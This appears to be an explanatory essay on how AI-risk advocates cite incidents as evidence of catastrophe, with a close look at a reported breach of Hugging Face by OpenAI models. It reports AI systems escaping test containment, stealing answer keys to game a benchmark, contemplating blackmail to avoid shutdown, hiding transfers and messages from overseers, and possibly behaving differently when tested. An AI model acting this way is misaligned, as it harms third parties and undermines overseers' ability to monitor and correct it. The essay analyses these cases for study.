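# How AI risk advocates cite present-day incidents as evidence

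## Who cites AI incidents, and what counts as one

Some researchers, campaigners and politicians argue that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or kill people on a vast scale, and that governments should act before it does. They usually focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The most pessimistic expect human extinction if anyone builds it. Others speak more broadly of catastrophic risk, which covers mass death, extinction and the permanent loss of human control.

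Campaigners against nuclear weapons can point to Hiroshima, but AI risk advocates have no comparable disaster to cite. If the gravest forecasts are right, the first one would leave nobody to learn from it. Advocates therefore cite smaller incidents: criminals who clone a voice to steal money, a teenager who died by suicide after months with a chatbot, software that broke into a company. Globaia's *The Risks*, an online visual guide to AI dangers, says that each incident "is a data point" and that "taken together, they trace the shape of a pattern".

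### The advocates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 aiming to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Within a few years it turned to the dangers, and it now wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they use incidents more to illustrate it than to support it. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and spends much of its effort briefing lawmakers. It once campaigned against deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people), but since the end of 2024 it has talked only about extinction. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and calls for a pause in building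 the most powerful systems.

Unlike ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, campaigns on many complaints about AI at once. In polling on a statement of principles that FLI promoted in early 2026, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. The first principle mostly concerns future systems, while the second concerns products already on sale. This broad platform attracts an unlikely mix of supporters. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Signing it does not commit them to believing that AI threatens human extinction.

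Bengio and UC Berkeley's Stuart Russell are the best-known academics among the advocates. US senator Bernie Sanders has appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit, Palisade Research, studies how AI systems might evade control. However, most specialists in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to all of humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

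AI companies are the awkward members of this group because they warn about products they keep building. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the usual example. Its staff know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and they also have something to sell. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an extinction warning also advertises the technology's power. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI"), a hostile Chinese commentary, complains that Anthropic warned of a dangerous threshold and quoted a price for access on the same web page. A warning can help sales and still be correct, but readers have more reason to want outside confirmation when the company reporting an alarming incident also profits from looking powerful.

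### Op-eds, testimony and paid video

Op-eds and testimony to legislatures are two of the three main ways advocates reach the public and lawmakers. Op-eds are the simplest, and the most famous is probably Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *Time*, which called for shutting down the largest AI training runs everywhere. An op-ed writer chooses the examples and faces no questions about them, whereas legislators can ask a witness what actually happened. In July 2023, two academics, Bengio and Russell, gave warnings at the same US Senate hearing as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic.

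Campaigns include street protests, open letters and advertising. One FLI letter calling for a halt to superintelligence had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety, another advocacy nonprofit, reported on it in its newsletter. In February 2026 FLI began an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reported that the campaign had a budget of up to $8 million and was starting in five states. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a local news outlet. Huxiu describes one of the campaign's themes, in which a mother tells of her child's suicide and the ad asks for AI regulation.

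During 2025 and 2026, several groups also began paying people who already had an online audience. These creators could reach far more viewers than the groups could on their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, took about a dozen experienced creators, one of whom had made videos about novels, and required that 60% of their output during the programme concern AI's effects on society.

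At a Frame event, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI danger, explained how he had rescued a failing video by changing its title. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

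Abramovitch estimated the cost of this attention in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, written for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. One video by the channel AI in Context cost about $126,000, including staff time. Rational Animations, which makes polished cartoons, had spent a total of about $4.4 million. Abramovitch multiplied views by video length and the share of each video watched, then weighted the result for the importance of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its fit with the funder's values. By that measure, good channels delivered 150 to 300 minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

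These figures are very uncertain. The audience weight alone could plausibly range from 0.1 to 100, so the ranking of channels depends heavily on the evaluator's taste. One creator replied that Abramovitch had undercounted the viewing of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs, and that his score should be 389, not 18. Minutes watched also measure only reach, not whether viewers were persuaded.

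The industry's allies also pay influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money to promote largely pro-industry articles, mostly without disclosing it. It is also not always clear who pays for warnings about AI risk. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a finished script about AI destroying humanity, which she turned down. According to Huxiu, the firm would not name its client, so nothing ties the offer to any of the groups above.

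### One headline, four causes

Defined broadly, to match how advocates use the word, an AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused, enabled or nearly caused harm, or acted against instructions. Public lists of incidents use slightly different definitions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best-known lists. The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm, and "hazard" for those that plausibly could have. Its most severe category is "AI disaster", which Globaia summarises as a serious incident that strains a community's capacity to cope, so the term can cover local events far less severe than extinction.

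None of these definitions depends on who or what was to blame, so calling an event an AI incident leaves its cause open. Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "AI agent empties customer's bank account" about a customer who let an agent pay the household bills. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions, with little human direction between steps.

Perhaps a thief stole the customer's password and ordered the agent to send the money abroad, and the agent correctly carried out the order. This would be misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system.

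Perhaps there was no thief. The customer may have typed "clear everything by Friday", meaning the unpaid bills, and the agent transferred all the money out of the account. Or the customer may have given a clear instruction, but the bank's server failed to confirm a payment and a bug made the agent resend it until the account was empty. Both are accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended, caused by human or system error, poor design or carelessness.

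Or perhaps the developer had trained the agent by rewarding it for never missing a payment, and the agent learned to gather money under its own control because that makes missed payments less likely. It moves the balance to an account that the customer cannot reach and labels the transfer a bank fee. Nobody ordered the transfer, and no code malfunctioned. This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The false label makes it scheming as well, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals.

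The customer loses the same amount in every version, but the fixes are very different. A better login would have stopped the thief, a confirmation screen would have caught the misunderstanding, and a patch would fix the repeated payment. To fix the agent that hoards money, the developer would have to change what training produces, which developers cannot yet do reliably. Only this last version is directly relevant to the fear that AI systems will pursue aims of their own.

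The borders between these categories are less clear than they look in the example. An agent that takes a vague instruction too literally is also, in a sense, pursuing something its user did not intend. One practical test is whether it would stop once the user explained what they meant. An incident can also have more than one cause. A thief, for instance, may succeed because the developer was careless. Researchers who classify real incidents often have to pick one cause and drop the rest. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, counts a single primary failure for each.

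Two more terms describe what an incident might lead to or stand for. Loss of control is a state in which people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only by accepting great expense or harm. No version of the emptied-account example qualifies as long as the bank can freeze the transfer and the customer can switch the agent off. A warning shot is a limited harmful event that people take as a sign of a much larger danger and as a reason to act. An event's audience therefore helps determine whether it counts as a warning shot and whether any policy changes afterwards.

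### What the databases collect

Incident lists mix these causes. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) showed two American police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women, a man accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour, a knife attacker who had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and an AI note-taker that had added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. Only the last case was an error by the AI system itself. Misuse also predominates over a full year, but by a smaller margin. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews sorted 346 AIID entries for 2025 and attributed 179 to deepfakes, with misuse more common than technical faults or accidents.

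The yearly total that advocates and journalists most often quote comes from the same database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and fewer than 100 in any year before 2022. Editors keep adding older cases, which is probably why Cybernews had a different total for the same year. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries between May and July 2026, but that is when the incidents were added to the database, not when they happened. One of the police cases on the September front page dates from 2022.

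A rise of 55% in a year sounds like growing danger. It may be. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count runs three quantities together, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

If people use AI twice as much and journalists become twice as likely to report what goes wrong, the incident count quadruples even though each use is as safe as before. A single entry can also cover many cases. Mengesha's team searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries summarized what happened to a great many people, and the researchers used software to estimate that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The increase was therefore sixfold in entries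 but at least five-thousandfold in estimated cases.

The OECD's automated monitor, which gathers news reports in many languages, shows a similar climb, peaking at 435 incidents in January 2026. But the OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Both lists depend on the press, since companies volunteer little. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. An event enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises AI's part in it, keeps a record and tells someone, and an editor or a program then picks up the story. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at each step multiply. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user is easily recorded when a screenshot spreads online,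 but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably never appear. Slow harms such as emotional dependence are also easily missed because, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes, they rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

This skew gives advocates plenty of frauds and deaths to cite, but *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which counts cases of apparent scheming by a different method, argues that news coverage tends to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. Newspapers have little reason to report an agent that disobeys an instruction and hides that it did so, if it does little harm. The general databases therefore probably have the least coverage of the behaviour that matters most to the argument about loss of control.

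Totals also grow as people repeat them. Globaia presents its 148 incidents as a sample from a far larger public record, for which it cites over 14,000 entries in the OECD monitor, over 5,000 in the AIID and over 1,700 in the AI Risk Repository at MIT. More than a third of the OECD entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted were hazards, in which no harm had occurred. They also counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the AIID, so the figure of 5,000 looks like a count of reports rather than incidents. The MIT repository lists 1,725 risks that various authors have described, whether or not they have happened.

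## How an incident is supposed to support a claim about catastrophe

A rising count of incidents is not yet a reason to expect a catastrophe. Advocates need an argument to connect the two, and op-eds and speeches usually leave most of it out. In full, it has four premises:

1. The event happened as described.
2. The system's own behaviour explains the event, rather than a human order.
3. That cause will persist or grow as AI systems improve.
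4. In more capable systems, the same cause could produce a catastrophe.

The argument works only if all four are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. If any of them is false, the incident is little evidence of a coming catastrophe, though one may still come for other reasons.

Much of the dispute over these premises in 2026 concerned a single event. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how, in July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers.

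### The event and its retellings

An AI company can profit from looking powerful, which gives readers a reason to suspect its reports of alarming incidents. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus passed on a software engineer's remark that OpenAI's account read like marketing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to a commentary with a title about whether the incident involved the first runaway agent or was "a very bad marketing stunt".

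The suspicion of advertising is weak for this breach, because Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hugging Face had also reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent had attacked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused training afterwards. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long worried about AI risk, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that this would be an expensive way to advertise. He promises to admit he was wrong if the pause turns out to have had some other reason.

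People who agree that an event took place may still cite different versions of it. Hugging Face promotes open models, which anyone can download and run, and Alexander accuses its chief executive of spreading accounts in which an open Chinese model heroically fought off the attack. Alexander says the model only analysed the logs afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then wrote a hugely popular summary that described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026) reported with approval, in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the summary "dangerously misleading". Seth still agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. An advocate who repeats Patel's version has to defend the claim about civilisations, which the argument doesn't need, as well as the claim that the break-in happened.

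### Who or what caused it

The tests in which models misbehave are sometimes badly built. OpenAI had switched off the filters that would normally block hacking, so Marcus regards the breach as a kind of upper bound, from an exercise that "stacked the deck". Anthropic's models also got into real companies' systems, on four occasions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

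Human error and misalignment both contributed to the incident. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach a real company, and it partly explains the attack, since Claude had been assigned to hack and given a false picture of its surroundings. But in its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and had carried on recklessly.

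The journalist Glyn Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the important issues. Advocates can drop the word without losing much, because their premise requires only that nobody ordered the agent to attack the company. They can say this without claiming that the agent rebelled or has any inner life.

The Hugging Face breach passes that test, though with a complication. ExploitGym, the benchmark the models were taking, gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to use the flaw to break into a system. David Spies, whose analysis Alexander quotes, found that many of the puzzles can also be solved in ways the designers did not intend. A second AI model fails those solutions, but the instructions don't make clear which route is intended. Stealing the answer key was therefore the only dependable way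 to get a high score. Alexander concludes that the models broke an explicit instruction to use "the intended method" while doing what their training had rewarded, "which is the whole problem!" On this account, the cause was a learned tendency to get the score by whatever route works, not an order or hostility to people.

### Whether the cause will last

Engineers fix faults, and a fixed fault predicts little about the next model. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) points out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, much as manufacturers did with cars and planes.

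Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes the danger of misalignment seriously but raised a related doubt about the Hugging Face breach. He suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people want. If so, the breach cannot show that alignment training fails. He feared that people worried about misalignment would overclaim and then "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Alexander called the warning useful but noted that it rested on a guess, since OpenAI had said only that the hacking filters were missing.

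Advocates reply that the cause is the training method, so no single patch will remove it. Developers improve agents by rewarding them for success on many automatically graded tasks. If some of those tasks share ExploitGym's flaw, the agent learns that cheating earns more reward than honest work. Replacing ExploitGym with a better test would not change what the agent has learned.

Newer models behave better, but it is hard to tell whether this means the cause of earlier incidents is gone. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree about why its successors did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, the cause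 remains and is harder to detect. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, describes the same difficulty with companies' published alignment scores in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

Some advocates accept that today's models behave well and still expect trouble. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained "very worried" about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from an internal company document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, current behaviour, good or bad, is a poor guide to later behaviour, so an advocate who relies on sudden change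 has less use for incidents.

### From a stolen answer key to a catastrophe

An AI that steals answers will not start killing people merely because it becomes more skilful. Barnett and colleagues also argue that there is a wide range of power between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. They say Microsoft is somewhere in that range today, because nobody could easily switch it off but it cannot conquer humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people will see failures and correct them.

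Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the essay criticizes, deny that the middle range helps enough. In their view, engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They compare slow progress in AI to enslaving young dragons that grow up slowly. Once mature, the dragons "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is a fair objection to the analogy, but the worry does not depend on it, because a correction that works on a system people can overpower may fail on a more powerful one.

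The most useful evidence on this premise comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlighted. To support the new rating, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

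In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

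METR describes the review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, the risk will rise as ability grows unless something else improves to replace it. This supports the advocates' claim that the risk is growing, but does not show that it will end in mass death. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capability as a reason for low risk a year earlier. Evaluators have to check that reason again with every new model, and it is becoming less convincing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at a different danger, AI speeding up AI research.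 It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Claims that need fewer premises

Advocates often claim much less than the full argument, in which case most of these objections don't apply. They may use an incident only to help readers picture an abstract danger. That requires none of the premises, since an invented example would do. Yudkowsky and Soares invent several, including an AI called Sable whose story takes up a third of their book. A real case is more vivid, and a writer who presents it as real needs to get the facts right, but the reasons for believing in the danger have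 to come from somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book gives hardly any such reasons.

An incident can also prove that something is possible. One confirmed case refutes the claim that AI would never do such a thing. The advocate has to show that the event happened and that the system's own behaviour explains it, but does not have to forecast anything.

Showing that something is possible matters more if people had seriously doubted it. Few specialists doubted that AI could carry out the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argued that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led people to expect it. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), went further and said he thought a downloadable model from 2025 could have done it with the right software around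 it. But benchmarks measure whether a model can hack when told to. The breach gave evidence of the model's tendencies as well as its skill, because it attacked a real company that nobody had told it to attack.

A claim about a trend is harder to support because it requires several events with the same kind of cause and a consistent way of counting them, and companies do not disclose incidents at a steady rate. By September 2026, Moody could list three major cases of agents evading containment, all made public within a few months. In one, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it many months before it became public. In August, Anthropic found the last of its four incidents, which had happened in January. As with the database totals, a cluster of announcements may reflect more disclosure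 as well as more misbehaviour.

An incident most easily supports the claim that a company or a government was unprepared. The cause hardly matters for this claim, because OpenAI failed to contain the agent whether it had troubling tendencies or merely met a badly designed test. Ptacek thought the breach was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI's containment was better. Marginal Revolution's post on the breach describes its author as optimistic about AI's economic effects, but still objects that Hugging Face had to bear the costs of OpenAI's experiment. It estimates that the models may have been loose for about a week before OpenAI realised what they were doing, and notes that nobody warned Hugging Face during the attack. Economists call a cost that one party imposes on another an externality, and externalities are a common reason for regulation.

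Chris Painter, METR's president, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 at a hearing entitled "Rogue AI". He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems", and discussed how to anticipate further incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators can act on this kind of testimony without holding any view about extinction, and accepting all of it would not in itself give them a reason to expect extinction.

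### How far one report should move belief

Most people who cite an incident would say that it makes catastrophe more likely to some degree, not that it proves anything. Probability theory has a standard way to work out the degree. Take the hypothesis that current ways of building AI will lead to a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a given report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. It is used like this:

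odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially gives the hypothesis a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then read a report of an incident. They think a report like it had a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability they give the hypothesis rises to about 14%.

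In 1,000 imagined worlds, the hypothesis is true in 100, and the report appears in 90 of those. It is false in the other 900, and the report appears in 540 of those. A reader of the report is in one of 630 worlds, so the chance that the hypothesis is true is 90 out of 630, or about 14%.

Now suppose the probability of such a report appearing was 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.06, and belief rises only from 10% to about 10.5%. Even an accurate and horrifying report can provide almost no information about the hypothesis if the reader should have expected it either way.

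Many AI incidents are probably closer to this second case. Millions of people use AI systems every day, researchers try to make them misbehave, and journalists and advocates look for the worst results. Anthropic's search for further break-ins covered roughly 481 million transcripts. With that much material, somebody will find something disturbing even if the technology is fairly safe. The relevant probability is the chance that such a report reaches the reader, which can be high even when the event is extremely rare.

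The same report can reasonably change one person's belief a lot and another's hardly at all. Suppose a sceptic also starts at 10%, but had thought there was only a 0.05 chance of seeing an agent break into a real company if the catastrophic hypothesis was false. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and the sceptic's belief should rise to about 67%. Alexander, by contrast, found it hard to understand anyone who changed their mind after the breach, because it seemed so predictable. He mentions that Yudkowsky says much the same after such events. The people who cite an incident most readily may therefore be the ones who learned least from it. They can still honestly use it to show people who had thought such an event unlikely that it has happened. But a sceptic can avoid this increase by deciding that flawed tests and weak containment made a break-in likely all along, even if the hypothesis is false.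 Much of the argument about any incident is about how likely it was if the hypothesis is false, which nobody has measured.

### Ten incidents with one cause

Advocates usually cite more than one incident, and a long list looks much stronger. If ten incidents were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. With the ratio of 1.5 from the example, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which would raise belief from 10% to about 87%.

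That calculation is valid only if learning of some incidents doesn't change how likely the others are, whether the hypothesis is true or false. If one faulty piece of software produced all ten, then after the first report the other nine are nearly certain in either case, so each has a ratio of about 1. Belief stays at about 14%, where it was after the first report. Multiplying by the first incident's ratio ten times would count the same evidence ten times.

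Anthropic's four break-ins all took place in tests built by a single outside partner, and all involved a mistaken connection to the internet. As evidence about how carefully the company ran its tests, they count as little more than one incident. They provide more evidence about the models, because several versions of Claude were involved and any of them could have stopped when the signs of a real network appeared. But one developer trained all of these versions using related methods, so the four incidents still amount to fewer than four independent observations.

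Newspaper coverage creates a similar dependence. Ten articles about one breach describe a single incident, and ten incidents that reporters went looking for after a famous breach are not fully independent either. Advocates could make a list more persuasive by choosing cases that differ in developer, training method and setting. If the same behaviour still appears, a local fault becomes a poor explanation. A shared cause in the training method itself would be a different matter, because that is what advocates are trying to establish. Finding it in many places would support their claim that the cause persists, but would be little evidence of how much damage it can do.

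### Does a mild first incident reassure?

The Hugging Face breach did little lasting damage. Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-founded Marginal Revolution, posted a series of updates about it, and Alexander attacked one of them on Astral Codex Ten. According to Alexander, Cowen argued that people should worry less because the first real example of the danger turned out not to be so bad.

Alexander replied with three analogies. A patient with early cancer notices only a mild cough. The first bomb at Pearl Harbor lands on an empty part of a ship. The edge of a hurricane brings light rain. In each case it would be absurd to conclude that the danger is small, because cancers and hurricanes get worse and many more bombs follow the first. Alexander argues that the first sign shows the danger is real, and that people should judge how bad it could get from everything else they know about it.

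Invented numbers can again illustrate both sides. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that AI agents would ever attack real targets without orders, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they did. That makes a 10% risk of catastrophe by this route. After the breach, the 50% becomes 100%. To end up less worried overall, this person would have to cut the 20% to below 10% because of one mild case. That would be too large a cut, because hardly anyone who feared a catastrophe had predicted that it would arrive with the first incident. Both the worried and the unworried would have expected early cases to be mild, so the mildness of this one should change their estimates only slightly, and Alexander has the stronger argument on this point.

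The case for reassurance is stronger if it rests on how people responded instead of on the damage. The earlier Marginal Revolution post, which called the breach very serious, also described it as "error-correcting", since people had detected, contained and disclosed it. The world is safer when people notice failures and repair them. But Alexander gives the defence less credit, saying that the models fully achieved their goal and went back to their exam. If so, the damage was small because the goal was modest, and the episode is weak evidence about what would happen with a more destructive one.

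A weakness of Alexander's analogies is that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe from start to finish, whereas doctors know how cancer develops from seeing millions of patients, and forecasters have watched a great many hurricanes. Alexander relies instead on two things people do know, that hacking can do serious harm and that AI keeps improving. Those are good grounds for expecting worse break-ins, but expecting extinction also requires the separate claim that a more capable system could do catastrophic harm before anyone stopped it.

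### What would count against the advocates

If a bad incident supports the theory of catastrophe, the lack of one ought to weaken it. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring this rule. The online appendix to the pair's book lists six kinds of evidence that AI systems have "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and writing self-spreading code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. But when a model behaves well, they call its behaviour noisy evidence, because its developers trained it to seem friendly.

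The essay compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. The essay also denies that the six cases point towards alien drives, because blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are familiar human failings that a theory of human-like drives explains better. It adds that the behaviours are rare, and that people hardly ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, despite millions of conversations a day in situations its developers never foresaw.

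Advocates can answer part of this charge with the likelihood ratio. A developer that trains a chatbot to sound friendly will get friendly talk whether or not the system would stay friendly with more power, so the ratio is close to 1 and Yudkowsky and Soares are right to give such talk little weight. Misconduct that persists despite training against it is more informative. But some good conduct is informative too. If an agent with real tools meets a situation its training did not cover and still does nothing harmful, it has passed a test it could have failed. If such cases can never count even slightly against a theory, its support does not come from evidence.

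In the earlier example, an advocate who accepts the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and so raises their estimate from 10% to 14% when the report appears, must also accept that the absence of any such report would have lowered it to about 3%. If they would have left their estimate unchanged without a report, they cannot justify raising it to 14% when one appears.

Alexander's round-up makes this harder. He expects warning shots to be useful for a while, but thinks a real superintelligence would take care not to provide any. Visible misbehaviour would then support the theory now, and its later absence would also fit the theory. The two can be consistent, since a weak system may misbehave openly while a strong one hides it. But visible misbehaviour would also decline if alignment succeeded. The disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute over the better behaviour of newer models is an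 early, small version of this problem. Telling the two explanations apart would require a way to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is unobserved.

In comments on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum repost, readers who defended the book mostly questioned the demand for incidents. One argued that the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so a sound logical argument should count even without examples, and complained that when researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial. Another thought the dispute over "alien" motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. These are reasonable defences of the theory, but they make incidents less important to it, because an advocate who says that present systems are too weak to show the problem cannot also treat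 their misbehaviour as strong confirmation.

Another commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI or what they supposedly imply. To bet, both sides must name in advance an observation that would count against their view. Bets work better for predictions about the next few years than for predictions of extinction, because nobody could collect after an extinction.

The companies' reassurances are no easier to test. Cotra writes that companies do not make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. METR makes the same complaint about one report, questioning whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Until someone can say how a dangerous model would have behaved differently from a safe one in a given test, people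 will largely have to guess the likelihood ratios for both the incidents that alarm one side and the clean results that reassure the other.

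## Fraud and cyberattacks by people, and the charge of conflation

Frauds and spying operations start with a human order, so they do not fit the premise that the system's own behaviour explains the event. Advocates therefore find these cases the hardest to use well. Critics accuse advocates who cite them of conflation, which means treating different kinds of harm, cause or scale as the same, so that evidence for one seems to support another.

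### Cloned voices in the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recording that imitated his voice. It began, "Too often we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation." ChatGPT had written the text, and a voice program had learned to imitate him from his Senate speeches, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator's Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023). In a clip that Grisales (2023) discussed on NPR, Blumenthal explained that neither the voice nor the words were his.

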